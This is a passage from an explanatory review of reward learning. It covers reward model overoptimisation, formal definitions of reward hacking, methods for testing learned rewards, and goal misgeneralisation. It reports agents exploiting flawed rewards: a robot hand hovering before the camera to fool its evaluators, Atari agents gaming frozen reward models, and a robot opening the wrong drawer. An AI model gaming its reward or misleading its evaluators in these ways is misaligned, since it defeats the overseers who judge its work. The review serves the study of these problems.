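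A larger reward model can fit its training data better but extrapolate worse. Tien and colleagues measured the distance between learned and true rewards, where 0 means the two are equivalent. On the states used to train the reward model, a larger network was closer to the true reward than a smaller one (0.210 against 0.233). On the states the agent reached during reinforcement learning, the larger network was further away (0.707 against 0.598).

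When two explanations fit the data equally well, chance may decide which one the reward model learns. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, built small grid worlds to test this. In some of them, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when the agent moves. In runs where the agent walks to the goal and stops, still water is a reliable sign of success, but the water also becomes still if the agent stops anywhere else. Across five random seeds, standard preference learning sometimes rewarded the goal and sometimes the misleading sign. In a version with lava to avoid, the average return was 8.7 with a standard deviation of 12.8.

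### Frozen reward models in Atari games

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz et al., 2018) reported that agents exploited learned rewards in video games. Each agent first learned to imitate an expert game tester, then improved using a reward model trained on comparisons between 1.7-second clips of gameplay. In most experiments, a program made the comparisons by picking the clip with the higher game score. The reward model and the agent trained together, with up to 6,800 comparisons spread over the run, so the comparisons kept covering the agent's latest behaviour.

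The method beat pure imitation in seven of nine games and reached superhuman scores in two, Pong and Enduro, though the Pong demonstrator was weak, losing by 8 points on average. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, comparisons alone produced no progress because the agent never reached anything interesting for the judge to compare, a problem that demonstrations solved.

The researchers then took the reward model from the best run of each game, froze it and trained a new agent on it. No agent did significantly better this way, even though a finished reward model should make the task easier. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, agents did much worse. Their learned reward rose sharply while their game scores collapsed.

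The first agent played well with these reward models because the agent and the reward model developed together. Whenever that agent began to exploit a loophole, clips of the behaviour went to the judge, who marked them down. The new agent took a different path through the game and found loopholes that nobody had labelled. Ibarz and colleagues trace some of them to timing. The learned reward usually tracked the game score well over 1,000 steps, but it was less precise over 25. For instance, if a reward model gives reward slightly before the agent picks up an object, the agent could keep approaching the object and backing away without picking it up.

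Comparisons also give little information about how much better one clip is than another. The label is the same whether a clip worth 10 points loses to one worth 11 or one worth 100. In Seaquest, a submarine game, the comparisons failed to convey how much more valuable it is to collect all the divers and bring them to the surface than to shoot enemies, and the agent never learned to surface.

Ibarz and colleagues found persistent exploitation only when the feedback had stopped, and concluded that continued feedback prevents it in Atari games. Continued feedback does not always work elsewhere. Tien and colleagues tried 50 rounds of it. In each round, they sampled ten runs from the current agent, compared them with each other and with the older runs, and updated the reward model and the agent. The reward model's test error stayed very low, but the agent continued to perform poorly.

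### Errors of the model and errors of the judge

In the experiments so far, the judge was mostly a program that used the true reward, and the reward model was wrong because it differed from the judge. But a reward model can also be wrong because its judge is wrong, even if it predicts the judge perfectly.

A robot hand trained by Christiano and colleagues learned to fool its evaluators by hovering between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp from that angle. Krakovna and colleagues classify this as a fault in the human feedback, distinct from a reward model that generalises badly, though both lead to specification gaming.

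More feedback improves the reward model when the judge can see the agent's error, but makes it worse when the judge can't. A judge who sees the feeding robot push a spoon past a patient's head will mark the clip down, which corrects the reward model. If the judge mistakes the hovering hand for a grasp, each new comparison reinforces the reward model's mistake. In that case, adding a second camera would help more than collecting more comparisons from the first.

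When Ibarz and colleagues replaced their program with paid human judges, the judges made both random and systematic errors. They mislabelled 5% to 10% of the comparisons, which had little effect in most games but did serious damage in Montezuma's Revenge. The systematic errors caused more trouble. The researchers had told the judges to consider only the outcome visible in each clip, but the judges tended to favour clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. This created what the researchers call "reward pits", where the agent repeated the same fruitless movements because they looked like exploration.

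In Montezuma's Revenge, the human judge also penalised deaths, which the game's score does not, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout, the judge cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent could gain reward by dropping the ball, because the restart offered an easy hit. Human judgements gave clearly worse results than the program in these three games and better results only in Beamrider. However, the researchers measured all results by the game's score, which doesn't reflect other legitimate preferences, such as a judge's wish to avoid deaths.

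Demonstrations can mislead a reward model too. In one version of the method, the researchers automatically labelled every clip from a demonstration as better than a clip from the newly cloned agent. This helped in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the demonstrator was far better than the agent. It lowered scores in Breakout, where the demonstrator averaged only 38 points and never tunnelled through the wall to make the ball bounce around behind it, which is the tactic that high scores depend on.

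### How far can an agent push a learned reward?

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how the true reward changes as answers are optimised against a learned reward. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used the score from a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true reward. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on that model's judgements. They then used the smaller models to improve a language model's answers, either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-n sampling, in which the language model generates n answers and the one with the highest score from the smaller reward model is kept.

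One question was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The table gives some of the answers a small reward model picked, with the longer ones paraphrased.

| n | Chosen answer | Learned reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something used for stirring or moving liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 30,000 | A pothole that damages passing vehicles | 0.95 | 0.55 |

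The right answer appeared among the first ten, but worse answers then replaced it because the reward model scored them higher. The stand-in for the true reward also wrongly rated the pothole above the sponge. Scores for a single question vary erratically like this, but averages over many questions follow smooth curves.

To describe the curves, Gao and colleagues measured how far optimisation had moved the language model from its starting point. Their distance *d* is the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence (KL) between the optimised policy and the initial one. The true reward R, set to 0 at the start, follows

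best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where α and β are constants fitted to the data, with different values for each method. For best-of-n, the divergence depends only on n:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

Take α = 1 and β = 0.25, values chosen for easy arithmetic:

| n | d | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 147 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 22,026 | 3 | 0.75 |

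The true reward peaks at d = α/2β, which is 2 in this example. Picking the best of 22,026 answers then gives no more true reward than picking the best of 6, although the learned reward is much higher. The true reward would fall back to its starting value at twice the peak distance, or at about 2.7 times the peak distance under the formula for reinforcement learning.

Gao and colleagues fitted the formulas to data rather than deriving them from theory. They chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails very close to the starting point, where it implies an infinite slope.

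Gao and colleagues suggest that α and β reflect different kinds of error. If the learned reward were the true reward plus independent random noise, and both followed normal distributions with an average of 0, then

average true reward of answers with learned reward x = x × V / (V + N)

where V is the variance of the true reward and N that of the noise. If the two variances were equal, half of any gain in learned reward would be real. This kind of error lowers α, the initial slope, and disappoints anybody who trusts the learned score, but the true reward would never fall. The fall needs something else, which they expect is mostly the reward model's failure on answers unlike its training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the reward model may keep rewarding length past the point where it helps. This is the spoon behind the head again, and β measures it.

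Larger reward models had a smaller β, so they withstood more optimisation. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely did better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation because its answers were better to begin with, but its true reward peaked at almost the same distance. This suggests that the larger model was not optimising the learned reward any more strongly, though Gao and colleagues tried only two sizes. Pan and colleagues, by contrast, found that larger agents sometimes exploited flawed rewards that smaller ones did not.

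The formula also estimates how much continued feedback would help. If designers train a fresh reward model at k evenly spaced points along the distance d, R rises by βd log k. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, reinforcement learning reaches its peak true reward of 1.36 at d = 2.7. Training in two rounds instead of one would raise the reward at that distance to 2.30. This estimate assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up, which Gao and colleagues did not test. Each further round adds less than the one before because the gain is proportional to log k.

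*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, calls this rise and fall "remarkably consistent" across alignment methods and model sizes. It also occurs in methods that adjust a language model directly from comparisons, without training a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fits those methods too, with half the error of a quadratic curve.

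Gao and colleagues could not find an equally clean rule for the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose that the best achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

√(min(log M, K))

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the largest divergence from the initial policy that the designers allow. In their theory, every possible answer has an independent, normally distributed true reward, and comparisons reveal which of the answers they cover is best. The best of M such draws improves only as the square root of log M. Once K exceeds log M, the agent has used up what the comparisons can tell it, and further optimisation can only exploit errors. Ten times as many comparisons therefore justify raising K by about 2.3.

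To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the judge and trained smaller reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest model, the √(log M) rule, where M is the number of comparisons, explained 99.2% of the variation in peak true reward. Plain log M explained 99.0% and a straight line 57.1%, so it is less certain that growth follows a square root than that it is slow. Over the range tested, a 500-fold increase in data raises √(log M) by only 40%. The researchers selected or reweighted existing answers rather than training a new policy, and they used no human judges.

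### When is a reward hackable?

The curves describe what happened in particular experiments. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a flawed reward could ever mislead an agent. Let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the average returns of a policy π under two reward functions. For a given environment and set of policies, the two rewards are hackable if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

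J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

A learned reward is hackable with respect to the true reward if some change of policy increases one and decreases the other. If no change of policy does this, the rewards are unhackable, and raising the learned reward can never lower the true one.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each truly worth 1. If it is rewarded 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and 0 for the kitchen, the reward is unhackable as long as the robot's choice of rooms isn't random. But if only the attic earns a reward, the robot scores higher by cleaning the attic alone (truly worth 1) than by cleaning the other two rooms (truly worth 2). Rewarding every room equally can also be safe or unsafe, depending on the rooms' true values. A reward of 1 per room is unhackable if the attic, bedroom and kitchen are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 2. If the kitchen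 is worth 3 instead, that reward wrongly ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom (truly worth 2.5) above cleaning the kitchen.

The safe cases disappear once the robot can act at random. Under the reward that ignores the kitchen, a policy that cleans only the attic, and does so with 90% probability, scores 0.9, while a policy that always cleans only the kitchen scores 0. Their true rewards are 0.9 and 1, so the learned reward favors the worse policy. Skalse and colleagues prove that if an agent can choose from all policies, including random ones, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. The result also holds when considering only nearly optimal policies, or only nearly deterministic ones.

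Skalse and colleagues proved that, for a finite set of policies, every reward has an unhackable partner that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) shows that this theorem needs an extra condition. If the policies differ only in how often the robot cleans the attic, any reward must rank them from least to most cleaning, from most to least, or all equal. Two rewards that are neither constant nor equivalent must then rank the policies in opposite orders, so they are hackable. The theorem holds once such cases are excluded. The paper also extends the definition to agents that plan with a learned model of their environment. Errors in that model can reverse the order of two policies even if the reward is correct, and such reversals are essentially unavoidable when the set of policies is large.

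A learned reward is hackable if a harmful change exists, even if training would never find it, so these results are less serious for learned rewards than they sound. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict, and it also covers harmless cases. A dishwashing robot's reward is hackable if some policy solves climate change and leaves the dishes dirty, but a robot is unlikely to discover that policy while learning to wash dishes. Still, they conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable, and recommend that designers use them to train a policy and then check that policy before deploying it.

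*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a definition closer to what designers worry about. It starts from a base policy, such as typical human driving, and requires the substitute reward to correlate with the true reward on that policy's behaviour. In the traffic task, average speed passes this test, because in ordinary traffic faster cars mean shorter journeys. The substitute is hackable if

true return of the policy that is best under the substitute < true return of the base policy

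*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts both this version and the one from Skalse and colleagues, and notes that this version is less strict.

The two definitions disagree about part of the overoptimisation curve. In the example with α = 1 and β = 0.25, moving from the best of 147 answers to the best of 22,026 raises the learned reward but lowers the true reward from 1.00 to 0.75, so the rewards are hackable in Skalse and colleagues' sense. But 0.75 is still better than the 0 that the language model earned before any optimisation, so the policy is not yet hacking its reward under the definition in *Correlated Proxies*. A designer needs Skalse and colleagues' stricter definition to decide whether to continue training, but the weaker one is enough to decide whether the trained agent is better than what it would replace.

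## How is a learned reward tested in the environment it came from?

A learned reward almost always contains errors that some policy could exploit, so designers need to find out whether training will lead an agent to exploit them. Researchers mainly use five kinds of test, which differ in what they can detect.

| Test | What it requires | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on held-out comparisons | More judgements | A reward model that never learned the judgements | Errors on behaviour unlike the data |
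| Score of the agent trained alongside the reward | The true reward | A reward that misled that agent | Loopholes away from that agent's path |
| Retraining a new agent from scratch | The true reward and another full training run | Loopholes that a new agent finds | Loopholes that the training algorithm doesn't find |
| Distance from the true reward | The true reward and a sample of transitions | Errors that have not yet affected any agent | Errors on transitions outside the sample |
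| Inspecting what the reward responds to | Someone who knows what should matter | Reliance on the wrong feature | Whether that reliance changes behaviour |

### Accuracy on held-out comparisons

The easiest test is to count how often the reward model gives a higher score to the option the judge chose, using comparisons it was not trained on. The feeding robot's reward model passed this test easily, but the robot still behaved badly. This can happen when high average accuracy hides poor accuracy on a small group of cases.

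Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, found such a group when they tested Robometer, a reward model that scores a robot's camera images against a written instruction. The instruction was to open the middle drawer, and in some failed runs the robot opened the upper one. Luo and colleagues measured accuracy as the chance that a random success gets a higher score than a random failure, so guessing would give 50%. Robometer's overall accuracy was 85%, but it was only 54% when the failure was a wrong drawer. The overall figure is a weighted average:

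overall accuracy = λ × accuracy on wrong-drawer failures + (1 − λ) × accuracy on other failures

where λ is the share of failures in which the robot opened the wrong drawer. That share was about 17%, which implies an accuracy of about 91% on the rest. Most of those other failures made little progress, so they were easy to recognise.

### Retraining a new agent

Studies of reward learning usually report how well the agent that trained alongside the reward model scores on the true reward. A good score shows that the learned reward worked for that agent, whose behaviour supplied the comparisons. In the retraining test, researchers freeze the learned reward, train a new agent on it from scratch and score that agent by the true reward. Ibarz and colleagues had used this test briefly on Atari games before McKinney, Krueger and colleagues devoted a whole paper to it, *On The Fragility of Learned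 Reward Functions* (2023).

McKinney and colleagues ran their main experiment on HalfCheetah, the two-legged runner. A program compared pairs of clips 2,000 times over 50 rounds, choosing between them with the probabilities that the Bradley-Terry formula gives for the true reward. Between rounds, the first agent trained on the latest version of the learned reward. The researchers varied the total length of this training from 1 million to 8 million steps but kept the number of comparisons the same. For each length, they learned ten rewards and trained five new agents on each reward, making 50 retraining runs.

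More training raised the first agent's true score but lowered the new agents' scores. Anyone who chose a reward by the first agent's score would therefore have tended to choose a worse one for retraining.

McKinney and colleagues suggest that the cause is the range of behaviour in the comparisons. With 8 million steps, the clips mostly showed good running, while with 1 million they ranged more evenly from bad to good. A new agent starts by moving at random, so it needs a reward that scores a slightly better attempt above a poor one. A reward model trained almost entirely on good running may give it little useful guidance. This hypothesis is based on the clips from example runs.

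In a second experiment, an agent moved around a 20-by-20 grid divided into two rooms by a wall with a narrow gap. The true reward was for staying in the "inside" room. The first agent usually stayed there, so the comparisons contained little information about the other room, and the reward model sometimes gave that room's cells a high reward by chance. With a single reward model, some new agents did much better than the first agent, but almost as many did much worse, with scores near zero. When McKinney and colleagues averaged five reward models, every new agent did at least as well as the first one. Averaging barely changed the first agents' scores, so the difference appeared only after retraining.

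Averaging helps because the five models are unlikely to all overrate the same unfamiliar cell. If their errors were independent, averaging would reduce the typical error by a factor of √5, or about 2.2. Averaging does not remove an error that all five models learned from the same data.

McKinney and colleagues note that their environments and true rewards were simple, and that failures in harder tasks may have other causes. They also don't know whether averaging, or training the first agent less, would help at a larger scale. In a smaller grid world, training the first agent longer did not make retraining noticeably worse.

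A failed retraining test matters mainly if the designer later wants to reuse the reward with a stronger algorithm or a different network. A designer who needs only the first agent can discard the reward. The repaired rewards in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* mostly passed a retraining test.

### When the score goes up and so does the fault

Like Tien and colleagues, Luo and colleagues trained agents on the true reward for comparison. In the drawer task, the comparison revealed a problem that the success rate alone would not have shown. They started from a policy that opened the correct drawer in 17.2% of runs and the wrong one in 14.1%, then trained it further on each reward. The table shows the change in percentage points, averaged over five training runs.

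| Reward used in training | Right drawer opened | Only the wrong drawer opened |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer, frozen | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| True reward | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Someone who checked only the success rate would have concluded that Robometer worked. On a real robot arm, too, successes rose after training on Robometer, but wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3% of trials to 24.2%. Successes also rose after training on the true reward, with wrong-drawer failures at 10.0%.

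### Measuring the distance from the true reward

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed comparing a learned reward with the true one without training an agent. Their measure, Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), ignores three kinds of difference that never change which policy is best: potential-based shaping, multiplication by a positive number, and adding a constant to the reward at every step.

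The first stage removes the shaping. It replaces the reward for each transition, from state s to state s′ by action a, with

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γM(s′) − M(s) − γM

where M(s) is the average reward for leaving state s with a random action and arriving in a random state, and M is the average of M(s) over random states s. Shaping that gives a state a high potential raises the reward for entering it and lowers the average reward for leaving it, so the two effects cancel. The second stage calculates the correlation ρ between the two corrected rewards over a sample of transitions, and turns it into a distance:

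distance = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites.

Suppose an environment has two states, x and y, and gives a reward of 1 for every step that ends in y. A shaped version of this reward assigns a potential of 0 to x and 10 to y, with a discount factor of 0.9.

| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward | Either reward after correction |
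|---|---|---|---|
| x to x | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| x to y | 1 | 10 | 0.5 |
| y to x | 0 | −10 | −0.5 |
| y to y | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

For the shaped reward, M(x) is 5, M(y) is −5 and M is 0, so the corrected reward for the step from x to y is 10 − 4.5 − 5 = 0.5. The EPIC distance between the two rewards is 0. Without the correction, the same formula would give a distance of 0.38, even though the two rewards always lead to the same behaviour.

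Gleave and colleagues prove that the distance limits how much true return an agent can lose by following the best policy for the learned reward:

loss ≤ 16K × size of the true reward × distance / (1 − γ)

K measures how much more often the best policies make some transition than it appears in the sample, and is at least 1. The bound is loose. If the discount factor is 0.99 and the true reward is always 1 or −1, two policies' returns can differ by at most 200, so the bound is uninformative unless the distance is below 0.125.

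In practice, the distance was more useful than the bound suggests. Gleave and colleagues learned rewards for a maze in which the agent must get round a wall to reach a goal. One reward model learned from steps labelled with their true reward, and another from preference comparisons. Two more used adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, in which the reward model learns to tell the agent's behaviour from the demonstrator's while the agent learns to make the two harder to tell apart. The new agents' scores are averages over nine training runs.

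| Reward | EPIC distance | Agent trained alongside | New agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | – | −5.2 |
| Learned from labelled steps | 0.03 | – | −5.5 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.06 | – | −5.6 |
| Adversarial, states only | 0.40 | −5.4 | −27.3 |
| Adversarial, states and actions | 0.89 | −5.1 | −30.7 |

The agents trained alongside the adversarial rewards did about as well as one trained on the true reward, but both the distance and the retraining test showed that those rewards were poor.

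Gleave and colleagues also designed a reward to defeat their own measure. It was identical to the true reward except at one remote spot, where it was higher than at the goal. New agents trained on it scored −30.4. Yet its distance from the true reward was only 0.017 when the sampled transitions came from random movement, and almost 0 when they came from an expert, because neither often went near the spot. A mixture of the two covered more of the maze and gave a distance of 0.40, so the result depends on the choice of sample as well as the formula.

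### What later distances correct

EPIC calculates its averages by pairing states at random, including states that no single step could connect. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a home robot teleporting across a room. A learned reward's output for that step is arbitrary because nothing like it appears in the training data. Gleave and colleagues included such steps deliberately, since a step that is impossible in one environment may be possible in another.

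Wulfe and colleagues' alternative to EPIC, DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance), uses a model of the environment to compare rewards only on steps that are possible or nearly so. They tested both measures on Reacher, a two-jointed arm. New agents scored 82.3 when trained with a reward learned from labelled steps and 32.8 with one learned from comparisons. Using steps from random movement, EPIC wrongly rated the comparison-based reward as closer to the true one (0.165 against 0.182), while DARD rated the label-based reward as closer (0.050 against 0.064). DARD is unreliable when neighbouring steps all have almost the same reward, because noise in the learned reward then dominates the measured distance.

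Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, point out that both measures can report a difference between rewards that rank all policies identically. Neither fully allows for shifts of reward between the possible outcomes of one action. Their own family of distances, STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison), also removes these shifts. The distance is 0 exactly when two rewards rank every policy the same way, and it limits the damage from both sides:

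L × distance ≤ worst possible loss ≤ U × distance

L and U are positive constants for a given environment. The loss is the drop in true return when an agent switches to a policy that scores at least as high under the learned reward, divided by the gap between the best and worst possible true returns. EPIC has no such lower bound, so a large EPIC distance does not prove that a reward is dangerous.

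Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments. The correlation between the distance and the true return lost was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for a version of STARC otherwise calculated in the same way. In Reacher, however, they had to estimate the distance from samples. The estimated distance between the true reward and a shaped copy of it was 0.90, when it should have been 0, and the distance to its exact opposite was 1.71. The estimates still ranked the rewards correctly, but a single estimate was hard to interpret on its own.

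In *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025) object that STARC requires estimating future return from each state, which can take nearly as much computation as the training it was meant to avoid. They also criticise EPIC and DARD for needing samples of most transitions. A 10 by 10 grid has at least 10,000 conceivable transitions, but an agent that moves one cell at a time can make fewer than 400 of them. Their own distance adds more averages to the correction to reduce the distortion from missing transitions.

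### Inspecting what the reward responds to

In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) examined reward models with saliency maps, which show how strongly each pixel affects the output. In one grid world, the goal appeared at random in the top left or bottom right corner. The reward model took as input an image from before each step and one from after it, and was trained on an expert's steps labelled with their true reward. The correct reward is 1 if the goal was visible before the step and the agent covers it afterwards, and 0 otherwise.

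The saliency maps showed that the model was using almost nothing from the first image, so it could not be following that rule. Michaud and colleagues guessed that the model output 0 if a goal was visible in the second image and 1 if none was. This works because the agent covers the goal when it reaches it. They tested their guess with handmade images. When they removed the goal, the output was close to 1, although the agent had not reached a goal. When they added a second goal, the output was close to 0, although the agent had just reached the first.

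The reward nevertheless trained good agents, even in a version of the grid with a goal in both corners. There, its output was about 0 at a goal and slightly below 0 elsewhere, so reaching a goal was still the best thing to do. Michaud and colleagues imagine an environment where touching some object makes all the goals disappear. This reward would fail badly there, because the agent would head for that object and earn no true reward.

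They found a similar shortcut in the Atari game Seaquest, where the reward model responded mostly to the score display. In Breakout, the display changes one step too late to be useful, and the model responded to the ball instead. They recommend hiding the score when testing reward learning on Atari games, as Brown and colleagues had done.

Saliency maps can therefore reveal a wrong reason behind correct behaviour, which neither held-out accuracy nor retraining would reveal here. But they can't show whether the wrong reason matters, because the size of a change in the reward output doesn't determine its effect on the best policy. Doubling every reward changes the output a great deal without affecting the best policy, while swapping the rewards of the two best states may change that policy completely even though the output barely changes.

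### Tasks that isolate one fault

If a learned reward fails in a complicated environment, it is often hard to tell which part of the method is to blame. Freire, Gleave and colleagues (2020), in *DERAIL*, built a set of very simple tasks, each intended to expose one weakness. These are some of them:

| Task | Set-up | Weakness it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| RiskyPath | A short cut earns either 1 or −100 with equal chance, and a slower path safely earns 1 | Treating lucky outcomes as if the agent could choose them |
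| EarlyTerm | Every step earns 1 in one version and −1 in the other, and the agent can end the run early | A built-in bias towards long or short runs |
| NoisyObs | The agent's two coordinates come with 20 random numbers | Reliance on irrelevant inputs |
| Branching | Only one sequence of ten choices earns anything | Too little exploration |
| InitShift | The learner starts in a place from which it cannot reach the states the demonstrator visited | Dependence on demonstrated states |

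Freire and colleagues ran each method 15 times per task. On RiskyPath, the original maximum-entropy method did badly, as they expected, and the later version that handles chance events did well. On EarlyTerm, different implementations of the same imitation algorithm showed opposite biases. Two matched the expert when each step earned 1 and did worse than random when each step earned −1, while a third did the reverse. In a game that rewards staying alive, the first two would have looked better than they were.

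Learning from preference comparisons was the only approach that succeeded on InitShift, but it often failed on Branching. Freire and colleagues suggest that the agent can prevent the reward model from learning about good behaviour. When the agent first reaches a valuable state, the reward model's output there is arbitrary and probably lower than for states the agent already seeks out. The agent then learns to avoid the state, so it rarely appears in later comparisons. Making 10% of the agent's actions random while collecting clips gave the most stable results of the three remedies they tried. This fits McKinney and colleagues' suggestion that a reward model needs training data covering a wide range of behaviour.

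### Testing without a known true reward

Retraining tests, distances and diagnostic tasks all require a true reward for comparison, and DERAIL also assumes an optimal demonstrator. The 2025 survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends distances particularly where data with true rewards is available. But people mostly use reward learning because they can't write down the true reward.

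Gleave and colleagues suggest training a stand-in for the true reward on a large set of human data. EPIC distances obey the triangle inequality, so if the stand-in is within 0.10 of the true reward, a learned reward that is 0.05 from the stand-in is at most 0.15 from the true reward. Someone still has to establish the 0.10 bound. Gleave and colleagues also suggest grouping reward models trained by different methods, since a result that several methods agree on is more likely to be right. Agreement is weaker evidence if all the models learned from judges who make the same mistake.

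Another option is to compare the learned reward with people's own rankings. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, introduced in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), measures how well they agree. If there are no ties, the formula in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) reduces to

(pairs ranked the same way − pairs ranked the opposite way) / all pairs

so agreement on eight pairs out of ten gives 0.6. The scale runs from −1 to 1. Researchers also use it where the true reward is known. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), for example, a new method had the highest coefficient on two of three simulated robot tasks.

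*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) uses the coefficient instead of training agents, which would have taken too much compute. It argues that ranking a large and varied set of runs is more informative than looking only at the runs a trained agent produces. However, without ties the coefficient is twice the accuracy minus 1, so Tien and colleagues' reward model for Reacher would score about 0.93, even though the agent trained on it usually failed.

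Luo and colleagues' check concentrates on the errors that training is likely to amplify. It assumes that training keeps the new policy close to the initial one, in which case the best trade-off changes the frequency of each outcome according to

new frequency ∝ old frequency × exp(reward / β)

where β sets how strongly training holds the policy back. Suppose that 17% of runs open the right drawer, 14% open the wrong one and 69% achieve nothing, with learned rewards of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.2. If β is 0.5, the new frequencies are 27%, 23% and 50%. Wrong-drawer runs become more common although they score no higher than successes, because they replace runs that scored much lower.

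The check therefore needs only runs of the initial policy, sorted by outcome and scored by the reward model. Before training robots to stack a cube, Luo and colleagues used the check to predict which of three arrangements would lead the robot to stack the wrong cube more often. Training on Robometer raised wrong-cube stacks from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and did not increase them in the other two. But the check can't predict a failure that the initial policy never produces, or one that nobody counted separately.

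## Do learned rewards still work when the environment changes?

One argument for learning a reward instead of copying a policy is that a goal still makes sense when the environment changes. A transfer test checks this by using a learned reward or policy in an environment that differs from the one demonstrated. If the agent fails there, the learned reward may be wrong for the new environment, or the reward may be right but the policy may not work there. Researchers test the reward by applying the retraining test in the new environment, and they test the policy by running it there without further training.

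### A correct reward and the wrong goal

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) uses the video game CoinRun to show that a policy can fail even when its reward is correct. The agent starts at the left of each level and must get past enemies and obstacles. It earns 10 for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else, which is what the designers wanted. The levels were randomly generated, so the agent could not succeed by memorising a route, but during training the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent still ran skilfully to the right-hand end and generally ignored the coin.

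This is called goal misgeneralisation. The agent keeps its skills in the new environment but pursues a different goal from the one its reward describes. In specification gaming, the agent scores well because the reward was badly chosen, as with the circling boat. The CoinRun agent's reward was well chosen, but the agent still scores badly in the new environment because going to the coin or to the end of the level earned the same reward on every training level.

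When two goals earn the same reward, the agent tends to learn the easier one. Langosco and colleagues suggest that a goal is easier to learn if it depends on simpler features or gives the agent more frequent signs of progress. In one of their mazes, an agent trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, and it went to the gem 89% of the time. In another, the agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and opening a chest used up a key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to collect every key. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them.

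To separate goal misgeneralisation from plain incompetence, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of a run τ. Either an agent produced it in pursuit of some reward R, or a "device" d did, meaning a fixed policy that pursues nothing:

p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) × prior(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) × prior(d)

A policy has misgeneralised its goal if it earns little reward in the new environment and its behaviour there is, on average, more probable for an agent pursuing a goal than for a system without one. In a small grid world, one policy reliably went to where the goal used to be, and the estimated probability that it was an agent was above 99.9%. The probability was about 7% for another policy, which got stuck when its starting position changed. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

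Langosco and colleagues also looked at the critic, a second network that predicts future reward and guides the policy's training. Its prediction was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. The policy had learned a goal other than reaching the coin or the end of the level. When the researchers let the agent walk through the wall at the end of the level, the critic's prediction peaked just before the wall, but the agent kept going through it all 114 times.

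More varied training helps. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) spread the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level, and the agent then found coins anywhere. But a little variety is not always enough. An agent trained to find cheese in a maze kept relying on the cheese's usual location until the researchers spread the cheese over a fairly large region. *CoinRun* (2023) instead let an agent keep learning in the test levels without any information about reward, and the agent learned to pursue the coin.

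CoinRun shows that a policy can fail in a new environment even when its reward is correct. But a reward model trained only on levels with the coin at the end could make the same mistake as the critic and reward the agent for reaching the wall. Retraining an agent on that reward would not help, even in levels with the coin elsewhere.

### Why a reward should depend on the state

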